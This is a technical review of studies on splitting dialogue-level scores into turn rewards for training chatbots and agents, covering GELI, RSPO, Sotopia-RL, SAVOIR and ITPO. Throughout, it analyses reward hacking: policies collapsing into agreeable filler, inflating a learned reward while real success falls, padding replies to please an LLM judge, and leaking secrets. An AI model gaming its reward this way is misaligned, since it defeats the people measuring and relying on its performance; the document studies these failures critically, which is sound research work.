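Training on redistributed scores did not avoid reward exploitation everywhere. On a set of emotional-support conversations, the version with behaviour descriptions raised willingness to talk again from 17 to 40 per cent. Over the same training, the share of replies that made sense fell from 92 to 77 per cent, and the share specific to what the user had said fell from 89 to 76 per cent. The rewards were based on a rating of how good people felt, so they roughly favour a policy that makes people feel better while making less sense. The text-only version's gains on CANDOR did not carry over to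 SODA, where it did slightly worse than the untrained model on five of the nine descriptions.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* also reports that the squared error between the summed turn rewards and the true rating was 25 for the text-only version, compared with 172 for regression. The paper presents this as evidence that language models split scores more accurately.

But o3-mini's prompt included the rating and instructed it to make the turn rewards add up to that rating. If the 25 describes o3-mini's own numbers, it measures how well o3-mini follows that instruction and adds. Dividing the rating evenly among the turns would score zero, the best possible result.

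The figure would mean much more if it described the small reward model, which never sees the rating. The paper's formula for the error refers to that model, but the labels in its results table name the language model. If the figure described the small model, that model would have predicted people's feelings about a half-hour call to within about 5 points after training on only 360 calls. It would also have accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 30 per cent for the best regression. That is hard to believe from a conversation's text alone, so the figure more likely describes the language model. The comparison with older methods is also uneven, because their errors are copied from the GELI paper, which tested on 50 calls, while the new study set aside 40.

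So more accurate totals cannot explain the better ratings. A more plausible reason is that o3-mini, like the facial expressions, added evidence from outside the whole-dialogue ratings, in this case about which remarks matter in a conversation.

The method violates the same two invariance conditions that GELI does. The small reward model's turn rewards need not add up to the rating of a new conversation, and the policy trains on single replies.

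### A flat reward or an exploited one?

Lee and colleagues favour the view that the regression-trained model failed because its reward contained almost no information, rather than because it exploited errors in the reward. They found that the regression model's rewards varied little and often settled near the average, with a variance of 0.023, compared with 0.078 once facial expressions were added. Randomised regression penalises differences between turns, which would make the rewards vary less.

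The regression model gave an average turn about 0.47 points, which over some 160 turns adds up to a typical rating of 75. The standard deviation of its turn rewards was 0.15, so a message one standard deviation better than average would raise the predicted rating by 0.15 points. The prediction for a whole call was typically off by 13 points. With so few ratings and so much error in each, it would be hard to tell from the data whether such small differences between messages were real.

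Llama 2 moved far from its original style, to one in which almost every reply is a form of "totally". A completely flat reward would not have caused this. If every reply gets the same reward, subtracting the baseline gives every reply a weight of zero, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model remains.

Small differences in reward are enough to cause such a move. The training settings in both papers list score normalisation, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.15, a gap of 0.15 between two replies becomes a gap of 1. If most of the small differences are errors, normalisation enlarges them along with the real differences, and the policy learns to exploit whichever errors it encounters.

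A flat reward is therefore compatible with exploitation. It is still unclear where the errors came from. Perhaps the reward model had learned that people who enjoy a call tend to hear a lot of agreement, and so overrated agreement wherever it appeared. That would be the kind of systematic error described earlier for cheerful replies. Or the reward model may not have overrated agreement in particular, and one unstable run happened to end in replies that agreed a lot. The fragments of instructions in the replies look more like a general breakdown than the exploitation of a specific error.

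Neither paper reports either of two simple tests that would separate these explanations. The first is to compare the regression model's reward for "Totally" with its reward for an ordinary reply. The second is to repeat the training several times and see whether the same filler comes back.

The rewards' insensitivity to the listener's face, a popular diagnosis, cannot by itself explain why the regression-trained model did badly. Lee and colleagues point out that the regression rewards hardly differed between messages that made the listener look happy and messages that didn't. The gap was 0.007, compared with 0.063 for GELI. But when o3-mini split the score using only the text, the gap was −0.001, and the model trained on those rewards improved.

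Until somebody runs those tests, GELI is good evidence that training on a redistributed score can damage a chatbot, but only weak evidence of how. The agreeable filler is what one would expect if the redistribution gave agreement too much credit, but a single run can't establish that this was the cause.

### Reward up, success down in a web shop

*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer example of failure in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where software can check the result. A language model receives a product description, searches, clicks through pages and buys something, and the site scores the purchase by how well it matches the description. Each action is a turn, and the site's pages take the place of a user's replies.

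The reward model closely resembles GELI's regression. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model takes the run so far and the latest action, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs for a run add up to the outcome, which lies between 0 and 1. The training uses no labels for individual steps, so this is redistribution in the strict sense.

Liu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these inferred rewards alone. The success rate rose at first and later fell, while the average inferred reward rose throughout.

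That pattern rules out the explanations that make GELI's results hard to interpret. If the reward had been flat, the policy could not have increased it. If the policy had broken down, its reward should have fallen along with its success. The early improvement also shows that the inferred reward was a useful guide to behaviour near the runs used to fit the reward model, but stopped being useful as the policy moved away from them.

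The way the rewards were used in training narrows down the fault further. GRPO took eight runs at the same task, added up each run's inferred rewards and compared the totals. It gave every action in a run the same weight, based on that run's total, so dividing the total wrongly among the actions could do no harm. Short-sightedness from one-turn training can also be ruled out, because the policy wasn't trained on single turns. The fault was in the totals themselves, which rose on runs whose true outcome had not improved. This breaks the condition that turn rewards add up to the true score on everything the policy can produce.

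Training used only the total reward, which turned a dense reward back into a sparse one, supplied by a learned model instead of the shop. A reward model that read the whole episode and predicted its outcome directly might have failed as well, which limits what we can conclude from this result.

Adding up separate predictions gives the model one more way to reach a high total. The true outcome can never exceed 1, but each step can score almost that much. Ten steps scored at 0.2 each would total 2, twice the value of a perfect purchase. A single prediction limited to the range from 0 to 1 could not be inflated this way. It is unclear whether the trained model did this, since Liu and colleagues show the two curves without describing what the model did in the shop.

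### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

Liu and colleagues showed that the inferred reward misleads a policy in the long run, so they use it only for short stretches of training. Their method, reward-swap policy optimisation, repeats the following cycle.

1. Copy the current policy and train the copy for three updates on the inferred rewards.
2. Let the copy attempt a batch of tasks. Discard the inferred rewards for these runs and record their true outcomes instead.
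3. Return to the original policy and train it for three updates on true outcomes. Seven eighths of the data comes from its own new runs, and one eighth from the copy's highest-scoring ones.
4. Throw away the copy and its runs, and start again from the updated policy.

The inferred reward thus determines which runs are available to the policy, while the outcome in the shop determines which of them count as good. If the copy learns to collect inferred reward without buying the right product, its runs get low outcomes and are unlikely to be replayed. The update corrects for the somewhat different probabilities with which the copy and the original choose actions.

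The researchers tested this with the training algorithms GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, which extends GRPO by also comparing individual steps. The second environment, ALFWorld, consists of household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it away. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over three runs, first for ordinary training on outcomes and then for the reward swap.

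| Algorithm | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.1 → 70.6 | 68.5 → 75.0 | 69.0 → 74.7 | 78.4 → 80.2 |
| GiGPO | 67.4 → 75.3 | 75.3 → 77.3 | 88.8 → 90.4 | 92.4 → 95.3 |
| PPO | 57.3 → 69.3 | 70.6 → 74.0 | 68.0 → 76.6 | 80.7 → 83.1 |

All twelve comparisons favour the reward swap. Many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so their consistency is more persuasive than the size of any one gap. The larger model gains less on average, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to it already trying a wider variety of approaches without the swap.

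The reward swap uses more runs than ordinary training in this comparison. Both methods make 150 updates to the final policy with the same amount of data per update, but the reward swap also has to train the copy and collect its runs. Based on the published settings, one cycle takes 896 runs, while ordinary training takes 384 for the same three updates. The comparison doesn't show how ordinary training would perform with 2.3 times as many runs, which would matter to a developer who pays for each one.

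The researchers partly answered this with an ablation that changed only what the copy was trained on. They kept the copy and all its extra runs but used true outcomes instead of inferred rewards. With GRPO and the smaller model on WebShop, success was 64.1 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent for ordinary training and 70.6 per cent when the copy was trained on inferred rewards. Extra runs alone did not help, so the inferred reward seems to have led the copy to successful approaches that the policy was not finding by itself. Each figure is an average of three runs that differed by several points, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

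The success rate was only 57.0 per cent when the researchers replayed the policy's own earlier runs. It was even lower, at 12.8 per cent, when they picked from the copy's runs at random instead of taking the best. They think this happened because many attempts fail early in training, and failed attempts from a different policy make updates unstable.

How long the copy trained on the inferred reward also seemed to matter. In a separate set of tests on WebShop, ordinary GRPO reached 61.7 per cent. Three updates on the inferred reward per cycle raised this to 66.4, while five or ten brought no gain. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer training lets the copy start to exploit the reward model, which would fit the earlier rise and fall. But all the success rates in these tests are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each came from 128 tasks. If so, the gap between 61.7 and 66.4 is only six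 tasks. A copy that has trained for longer also differs more from the original policy, which would make its runs harder to learn from even if it had not exploited the reward model.

The same caution applies to a test that added random noise to the inferred rewards. The success rate was 64.1 per cent when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and 60.9 per cent when it was 0.3, so the larger amount of noise removed the advantage over ordinary training. This test covers only random error. The evidence that the method withstands systematic error is the main result, because those gains came from using the kind of inferred reward that had misled a policy when used alone.

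The final policy learns from true outcomes, so the way the score is split across turns can violate every invariance condition without changing what counts as success. A bad split can still waste runs by steering the copy toward dialogues that aren't useful.

This remedy is hard to apply to ordinary chatbots for two reasons. It needs a true outcome for every new run, which GELI's fixed set of rated calls could not supply. It also replays only the best runs, which is safer in a shop, where the same purchase always earns the same score. Customers' ratings vary more, and a cheerful customer may give a 9 to a reply that most would have rated 5. If training replays mainly the top-rated conversations, it will over-represent the replies that cheerful customers happened to receive, and those replies will again get credit they didn't earn.

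### Keeping the outcome in the reward

Like *TRACE*, other recent methods for training agents on long tasks add turn rewards to the true outcome and train on both together, rather than in separate phases. *AttnSR* (2026) does this on WebShop, ALFWorld and a set of simulated science tasks. It traces back from the end of a run to the steps that seem to have mattered, using the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the next part. It then rewards or penalizes those steps depending on how the run turned out.

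When the reward still includes the true outcome, a policy that drifts towards useless behaviour loses some reward, unlike in the WebShop run that used inferred rewards alone. The best policy may still change, however. *AttnSR* adds step rewards to the outcome, so a run's total generally differs from its true score. It calculates these rewards after the run has ended, so they depend on later events. As with other bonuses, whether they do harm depends on their size and how often the policy can collect them.

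## Do inferred turn rewards beat one reward per dialogue in conversation tasks?

A direct test would train two copies of a chatbot on the same conversations, one with turn rewards and one with a single score per dialogue, and then ask people which copy helped them more. The main studies of turn rewards in conversation each lack part of this test. Sotopia-RL, the method of Yu and colleagues, has ratings from people but no true baseline trained with one score per dialogue. ITPO, the implicit-reward method, beats such a baseline in tests that used only simulated users.

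### What a fair comparison needs

Both copies need the same training conditions. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) is a good example, with a sparse control that uses the same simulated user, prompts, sampling and optimisation as the method under test. The only difference is that the control gives everything the agent writes in a conversation one weight, based on the final outcome.

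Unequal tuning can create a difference in scores that has little to do with the reward. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent trained on sparse rewards scored 68 per cent and one trained on dense rewards scored 54 per cent. The paper attributes about 10 of those 14 points to the sparse run's learning rate, which was three times the dense run's.

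The comparison also needs a real sparse baseline, in which the policy holds new conversations and each conversation gets one score that reinforces every turn in it. Developers who can't score new conversations can instead use a model that predicts the score of a whole conversation.

The comparison needs a measure that shares no model, prompt or labels with the training reward. If the model that supplied the reward also grades the trained policy, a higher grade may mean only that the policy has learned to produce responses that this model scores highly.

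### How Sotopia-RL credits each message

In the SOTOPIA environment, two language models play characters with private goals. One character might want a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. GPT-4o then scores each character's progress towards its goal from 0 to 10. The benchmark has 90 scenarios, 14 of which form a hard set.

Yu and colleagues collected conversations that GPT-4o held with itself and asked GPT-4o to grade how much each message contributed to the outcome. The reward for a message, $r_t=G\cdot\mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$, is the goal score times this grade on a scale from 0 to 1.

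To keep farewells from being overrated, the grading instructions limit any message sent after a character has reached its goal to at most 1, on a scale where 3 marks a significant contribution. Four people also graded the messages in 20 conversations, and their grades correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77. That is good agreement about which messages seem important, but it can't show that those messages caused the outcome.

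A 7-billion-parameter reward model then learned to predict these labels from the context and the message alone. The policy, also with 7 billion parameters, first learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. One-turn training with GRPO then sampled 16 candidate messages for each context and reinforced those with higher predicted rewards.

The full method uses three grades per message: for the goal, for the relationship between the characters and for new knowledge gained. Before averaging them, it rescales each kind of reward so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

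$$\text{rescaled reward}=\frac{r_t-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

The paper's notation suggests that the lowest and highest values used for rescaling come from the messages of one dialogue. If so, the dialogue score cancels, because it multiplies every term in the fraction. The best message in a failed conversation would then earn as much as the best message in a successful one, so the rewards would no longer redistribute the dialogue score. If the rescaling instead covers the whole dataset, the score still affects the rewards.

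With an imitation-trained model as the partner and GPT-4o as the judge, the goal scores were as follows.

| Training of the policy | Hard scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 | 7.80 |
| Full score to every message ("uniform") | 5.61 | 6.76 |
| Full score to one message | 6.64 | 7.72 |
| Shares that add up to the score | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Attributed credit, goal only | 7.21 | 8.11 |
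| Attributed credit, three dimensions | 7.81 | 8.57 |

On the hard scenarios, three of the five ways to assign credit did no better than imitation. One of the three gives the full positive score to a single message. Its instructions are to choose the message with the greatest impact, "whether it is bad or good", so a blunder can receive the whole reward.

When the turn rewards reflected only how well the policy got on with its partner, goal scores were 7.24 and 8.33, slightly higher than when they reflected progress towards the goal. It is therefore doubtful that the gain from turn rewards comes from identifying the messages that earned the goal score.

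Letting GPT-4o read the rest of the conversation before grading each message raised the full method's score by 1.12 points, from 6.69 to 7.81. The training was otherwise the same, so this is a fair test of whether the labeller should know the ending, but it doesn't compare the method with training on one reward per dialogue.

### The missing sparse baseline

The uniform baseline's 5.61 is weaker evidence against one reward per dialogue than it looks, because the baseline differs from sparse training. It labels every message in the stored conversations with the final score, fits a reward model to those labels, and then trains the policy on one turn at a time, without ever scoring the policy's own conversations.

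The fitted reward model predicts the average final score after a given message, assuming GPT-4o continues the conversation. This target is sensible in principle, but one ordinary message rarely changes the prediction much, and the stored conversations cover only 100 scenarios. Many of the small differences between candidates may therefore be errors. GRPO standardises rewards across the candidates, which enlarges small differences, as is suspected to have happened with GELI. The policy ended up more than a point below the imitation model it started from.

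Truly sparse training would not have used this reward model, and SOTOPIA's evaluator could have scored the new conversations. It is also somewhat unclear what the baseline was, because the main text gives each message the full score, while an appendix divides the score by the number of messages. Dividing the score would give messages from short conversations higher labels than equally good messages from long ones.

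*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It compares Sotopia-RL with imitation and with ArCHer, which learns from final outcomes by estimating how well a conversation is going at each turn. On 259 scenarios with four different partners, Sotopia-RL reached 48.6 per cent of its goals on average, compared with 47.4 per cent for imitation and 41.6 per cent for ArCHer.

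However, ArCHer was a weak baseline. With the three partners from the Qwen family, it averaged 39.3 per cent, compared with 38.8 for the same model before any training. It learned almost nothing, so its result can't show how well sparse rewards work. Sotopia-RL's lead over plain imitation was only 1.2 points, and its relationship score was lower than imitation's, even though the relationship was one of its three rewards.

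Results on the hard SOTOPIA scenarios were similar. Sotopia-RL averaged 5.09 out of 10, against 4.68 and 4.71 for the other two methods. But when GPT-5.5 played the partner, Sotopia-RL came last with 4.34, against 5.11 and 4.95. *SocialRL* proposes a competing method, so its authors had little reason to tune the older ones carefully. Even so, these results don't show the one-point lead over imitation that Yu and colleagues found.

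### Do other partners and judges rule out reward hacking?

Yu and colleagues argue that their gains don't come from reward hacking, because the gains persist when the partner or the judge changes. These are the hard-set results with five partners, all judged by GPT-4o.

| Partner | Imitation only | Goal credit | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained model | 6.76 | 7.21 | 7.75 |
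| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 6.57 | 7.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.61 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 5.57 | 6.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.64 |

The full method scores highest with every partner, though its lead is only 0.10 points with Claude. Goal credit scores lower than imitation when the partner is DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-72B. Without the imitation-trained partner, goal credit averages 6.39 and imitation 6.33, so almost none of goal credit's original gain of 0.45 carries over to other partners.

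Changing the partner tests whether a policy has learned to exploit one particular conversation partner, but not whether it has learned to please the judge. To test for that, Yu and colleagues had five language models grade the conversations. All five ranked the full method first, goal credit second and imitation last, so a quirk peculiar to GPT-4o can't explain the ranking.

A preference that language models share could explain part of it. Under the full method, the average message grew from 37 to 77 words and the average conversation from 14.4 to 19.6 turns. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of richer contributions, because they were checking for a collapse into short, templated replies. But length can also be padding. *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) points out that a conversation can score well on SOTOPIA's evaluation even if a character reaches its goal in the first turn and then keeps talking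 off-topic instead of ending it.

One-turn training doesn't directly reward extra turns, but it does encourage the policy to include something for each of the three rewards in a single message. In the camping conversation, one message sympathises with the friend, explains how to stay warm near the fire and asks to share the blanket. This may be good persuasion, or it may mainly give a judge more reasons to score the message highly.

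Training also made the policy reveal its character's secrets more often, which the reward did not account for. SOTOPIA scores secret-keeping from −10 to 0, and across all scenarios the score fell from −0.09 with imitation to −0.61 with the full method. Doubling the weight of the goal reward lowered it to −1.31. These changes are small on a ten-point scale, and longer messages may simply give the policy more chances to reveal secrets.

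Yu and colleagues also tested the reward models without training a policy on them. The imitation model wrote several candidate messages, and a reward model picked the best. This raised the goal score from 6.76 to 7.20 with the reward model based on shares that add up to the score, to 6.97 with goal credit, and to only 6.85 with the three-dimensional reward. The three-dimensional reward trained the best policy but was among the worst at choosing between ordinary messages. Its training gain probably came from moving the policy towards messages that the imitation model seldom writes, where both the reward model and the judge are harder to trust.

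The result also depends on details that shouldn't matter much. Doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the hard-set score to between 7.05 and 7.41. The largest drop, 0.76 points, is more than the 0.60 gained by using three dimensions instead of one. Adding a fourth dimension for believability lowered the score to 6.30, below imitation. Some of this variation may be due to chance differences between training runs, in which case the 0.60 gain is uncertain too.

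### SAVOIR's objection to credit in hindsight

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that Sotopia-RL credits a message for the outcome it happened to precede, and argue that a message should get credit for the later outcomes it makes more likely. In one example, a man selling a dresser admits that a handle has come off and adds that he still has the handle. Being honest about the flaw while offering a solution can make the sale more likely, even though the admission may look like a setback.

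Feng and colleagues replace GPT-4o's grades with simulation. Their method removes different combinations of messages from a conversation, lets language models continue from what remains, and credits each message with its average effect on the final scores. They train a reward model to predict these credits, then train the policy with GRPO, as in Sotopia-RL. Labeling takes a lot of computation. They estimate about 196 simulated continuations for a conversation with 16 messages from the agent, but their formula gives 388.

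The objection is partly right, because a labeller that reads one finished conversation has no direct evidence of how it would have gone if a message had been different. However, Sotopia-RL's reward model never receives the ending. Since it minimises squared error, it learns the average label across the different ways similar conversations continued, so good and bad luck after a message tend to cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove any systematic bias in the labels, such as a tendency to undervalue admissions like the seller's.

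SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the hard set with GPT-4o as the partner, while Feng and colleagues' run of Sotopia-RL scored 6.68. Simulating the future and dividing credit more fairly both seem to help, since using only simulated futures gave 6.89 and using only the fairer division gave 6.96.

But Yu and colleagues report 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, and 7.39 in another table. Sotopia-RL's reported scores therefore vary by 0.71 points, more than SAVOIR's lead of 0.50. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, the lead shrinks to 0.10.

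SAVOIR's largest lead over Sotopia-RL, on the full set of scenarios, is probably due to a copying error. Feng and colleagues list Sotopia-RL's goal score as 7.80 and its average over all dimensions as 3.55. Both numbers match the imitation-only model in Yu and colleagues' appendix, where Sotopia-RL scores 8.57 and 3.94. SAVOIR scored 8.43 and 3.85. The two papers used different conversation partners, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support a large lead.

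SAVOIR's experiments have no sparse baseline either. At most, they show that one way to assign turn credit works better than another.

### ITPO against a real sparse baseline

Wang and colleagues, who developed ITPO, ran the comparison that the SOTOPIA studies lack. Every new conversation receives an outcome score during training, and one baseline gives that score to every turn. ITPO instead uses the implicit reward $r_t$, the scaled log-ratio of two language models' probabilities for a turn. The normalised version, Norm-ITPO, turns these rewards into shares of the actual score:

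$$\tilde r_t=R(\tau)\,\frac{\exp(r_t/\eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(r_j/\eta)}$$

The temperature $\eta$ was 0.4 in all the experiments.

There were three tasks. In tutoring, a simulated student reveals a mathematics problem bit by bit, and the score is 1 if the final answer is correct. In document writing, a simulated user has a target article, and the score, BLEU, measures how closely the draft's wording matches it. In medical advice, a simulated patient describes symptoms, and a judge compares the diagnosis and recommendations with reference answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model played all the users, judged the tutoring and medical outcomes, and extracted the finished document for the BLEU calculation.

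The policy was a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table shows its results with RLOO. All the scores are out of 100.

| Reward | Tutoring | Writing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Dialogue score for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Language model's split | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
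| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO beat the sparse reward by 3.4, 7.5 and 4.1 points. With GRPO the margins were 4.8, 3.5 and 5.3 points, and with PPO they were 0.3, 4.6 and 4.0. Norm-ITPO led in all nine comparisons, which is persuasive even though the paper gives one figure per setting and no range across training runs. The conversations had at most five or six turns, so they could contain few of the routine turns that make sparse rewards noisy in Pernot and Retault's analysis.

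The random split is a control because it gives each turn a separate reward with no information about which turn mattered. It did about as well as the sparse reward in tutoring and writing and slightly worse in medical advice, so giving each turn its own reward is not enough. The gain has to come from how ITPO divides the score.

When the same 14-billion-parameter model split each dialogue's reward among its turns, training on those turn rewards beat training on the sparse reward in four of six comparisons using RLOO and GRPO. It scored 5.0 points higher in writing with RLOO but 3.3 lower in medical advice with GRPO. A stronger model might do better. When three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58 of their 64 choices and Norm-ITPO matched 48. Random picks would match about 16 on average, according to Wang and colleagues. They didn't train a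 policy on Gemini's turn rewards, so it is unclear whether closer agreement with experts would produce a better chatbot.

Assigning credit more finely does not always improve results. In medical advice, PRIME, which applies the implicit reward to each token instead of each turn, scored 61.4 with RLOO and 56.4 with GRPO, while the sparse reward scored 65.1 and 66.4.

### What the 34.4 per cent gain contains

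Wang and colleagues report that Norm-ITPO improved on the sparse reward by 34.4 per cent in tutoring. This is the gain in a combined score that subtracts a penalty for length, which rose from 21.8 to 29.3. The share of correct answers rose from 29.1 to 32.5 per cent, a relative gain of only 12 per cent.

The sparse-trained tutor wrote about 1,440 tokens per conversation, and the Norm-ITPO tutor wrote 620. Of the 7.5-point rise in the combined score, 3.4 points come from more correct answers and 4.1 from fewer tokens. Shorter tutoring is a benefit if the answers stay correct. But the number of tokens in each turn is known exactly, so penalizing each turn for its length doesn't require inferred turn rewards.

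The size of the penalty is also unclear. The paper gives it as 0.000005 per token, but the scores in its results table fit a penalty ten times as large. With the smaller penalty, the combined gain would be about 14 per cent.

In writing tasks, the outputs instead grew from 420 to 1,040 tokens as BLEU rose from 37.4 to 44.8. BLEU penalizes texts that are shorter than the target, so some of that improvement may come from writing more rather than understanding the user better.

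The medical score combines diagnosis and advice. A wrong diagnosis gets 0 out of 10. A correct one gets 8 to 10 if the advice matches the reference and adds nothing unnecessary, but only 1 or 2 if the advice is vague or padded with general tips about sleep and diet. If about 6 per cent of conversations moved from 2 to 9, the score would rise by the full 4.1 points with no increase in correct diagnoses.

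### Which invariance conditions does Norm-ITPO break?

The formulas show how Norm-ITPO could mislead a policy. This is a deduction, and Wang and colleagues did not observe such a failure.

Norm-ITPO meets the sum condition because the turns' shares add up to one and are multiplied by the actual score. It breaks the condition that a turn's reward depend only on the dialogue so far, since every later turn appears in the denominator and the score arrives at the end. The RLOO and GRPO versions also break the whole-dialogue condition because they leave out later rewards, and GRPO also standardises each turn position separately. The PPO version counts later rewards, so its only violation is that a turn's reward depends on later turns.

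Suppose a student leaves out part of a problem. If the tutor guesses the missing part and answers immediately, the answer is correct 60 per cent of the time. The conversation ends after that turn, so the turn receives the whole score, which averages 0.6. If the tutor asks for the missing part first, the answer is correct 90 per cent of the time, but the score is split between the question and the answer. With equal shares, the question receives an average of 0.45, so one-turn training favours guessing even though asking leads to a higher average dialogue score.

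Asking becomes the better choice if the question gets more than two thirds of the score. At a temperature of 0.4, this requires the question's implicit reward to exceed the answer's by more than about 0.28. A good credit model may produce that difference. In the earlier tutoring conversation, the turn that resolved an ambiguity did rank highest.

One-turn training on shares that add up to one favours short conversations, because each turn gets a larger share of the score when there are fewer turns. The random split has this bias too, since its average share is one divided by the number of turns. But its results don't show a consistent effect. With RLOO, tutoring conversations shrank from 1,440 to 1,180 tokens, while writing conversations grew from 420 to 860. The bias could still be present, because total tokens are only a rough guide to the number of turns.

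### How much of the gains do people confirm?

Yu and colleagues also had people rate Sotopia-RL's conversations, which is the best independent check in any of these studies. Four internal raters, who didn't know which model had produced each conversation, scored 28 hard-set conversations per model, with two raters for each conversation. The comparison model came from *SOTOPIA-π*, in which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate first GPT-4 and then its own best-rated conversations.

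| Model | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Sotopia-RL, goal credit | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Sotopia-RL, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

The full method scored 0.97 higher than SOTOPIA-π in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.48 higher, about half as much, in people's. Goal credit added a similar amount in both (0.37 and 0.39), but going from one dimension to three added 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings and only 0.09 in people's.

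Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's scores for the full method correlate strongly with people's, at 0.87. But correlation measures whether two raters agree on which conversations are better, so it isn't affected by the gap of almost two points between their scores.

The sample is too small to settle the question. If scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of 28 conversations each has a standard error of about 0.5, so none of the gains in people's ratings would be clearly different from zero. The tests with other partners also point the other way, with GPT-4o's scores showing almost no gain from goal credit but a clear gain from the extra dimensions.

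Still, earlier work gives reason to trust the smaller figure from human raters for the extra dimensions. *SOTOPIA* (2023) found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 for goals, 0.56 for relationships and 0.33 for knowledge. The full method added rewards for relationships and knowledge, on which a similar judge had agreed less with people.

A judge can overrate a policy even when training doesn't use turn rewards. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4 gave the best trained model 5.71 on the hard set, while people gave it 4.29. When GPT-4 played the same characters, it scored 5.89 from GPT-4 and 5.25 from people. The gap between GPT-4's scores and people's grew as training selected conversations that GPT-4 rated highly, although the method never split a score across turns. A policy trained on GPT-4o's dialogue scores alone might have been overrated just as much as one trained on turn rewards.

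In SAVOIR's human evaluation, five annotators rated how strategic the agents' messages were on a scale from 1 to 5, and SAVOIR averaged 4.06 to Sotopia-RL's 3.41. Annotators also found SAVOIR's turn credit fairer in 67 per cent of comparisons, and Sotopia-RL's in 16 per cent. But they were told to give the top mark for strategy only to messages with several tactical elements, such as framing and timing. The annotators confirmed that SAVOIR's style was more strategic, but they did not confirm its gain in goal scores because they did not rate whether the agents reached their goals.

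ITPO's gains have not been checked with an independent measure, because the same outcome scores were used for training and evaluation. The tutoring result is the hardest to inflate, since the judge checks an answer against a known solution. Norm-ITPO's lead over the sparse reward on that task was between 0.3 and 4.8 points, depending on the algorithm. Real students may not behave like the simulated ones, who were instructed to be vague at first and let the tutor ask questions. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, a 20-point gain with an ordinary language model as the user brought no measurable benefit to people, and ITPO's smaller gains were obtained with the same kind of simulated user.

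## What do tasks with checkable outcomes show about dense and sparse rewards?

ITPO beat a sparse reward in conversations with simulated users, but a language model supplied or helped to compute the scores for both training and testing. Customer-service benchmarks for tool-using agents measure success more objectively. In one, τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an order. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and changes them. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the one the correct actions would have produced, so the agent can't pass just by sounding helpful.

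### What the check catches

If a turn reward teaches the agent to say goodbye before it has processed the exchange, the reward rises while the success rate falls, making the reward hacking visible. According to *SpeechGym* (2026), which uses the benchmark's evaluator to train voice agents, some tasks also require specific information in the replies, such as a confirmation number, or a specific final state of the customer's phone. An agent has to pass every check in a task. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses the retail tasks because the customer in them has no tools and can't do the agent's work.

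Checking the database catches exploits that keep the agent from doing the task, but not those that only waste the customer's time. An agent that adds two extra farewells still passes, because they don't change the database.

Policies can also exploit a sparse reward. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents learning to navigate screens received most of their reward on the last turn, which normally had to contain a "complete" action. One model's outputs became much shorter while its reward rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to a shortcut involving the "complete" action.

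Open conversation has no correct database to compare with. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model over several turns on a learned preference reward, its score on a separate evaluation, MindEval, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. RSPO's web-shop run showed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to tool use. Effect sizes from the tool-use studies are harder to apply to conversation, because most of their turn rewards come from databases, reference actions or the simulated customer, and few come from splitting a final rating. These studies can show whether turn rewards speed up learning when the outcome check is sound, but not how often splitting a rating gives a farewell too much credit.

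### More information or better placement?

Dense rewards usually carry more information than sparse ones about how a conversation went, and attach it to particular turns. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences on τ²-bench's retail tasks.

In each run, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model held 48 practice conversations, six on each of eight tasks. The researchers then trained several copies of the model on those conversations, using a different reward for each copy. One copy learned from a pass-or-fail score, and another from a graded score that measures how much of the database the agent had corrected. Both scores gave every turn in a conversation the same weight.

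Two more copies used the graded score but divided each conversation's weight among its turns. One put the weight on the turns where the database moved closer to the correct state, and the other assigned the same shares to random turns. The table shows the average share of the required database changes that each copy made correctly on new tasks.

| Reward | Weight on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.522 |
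| Pass or fail | Every turn | 0.484 |
| Graded | Every turn | 0.563 |
| Graded, three levels only | Every turn | 0.560 |
| Graded | Turns with progress | 0.510 |
| Graded | Random turns | 0.513 |

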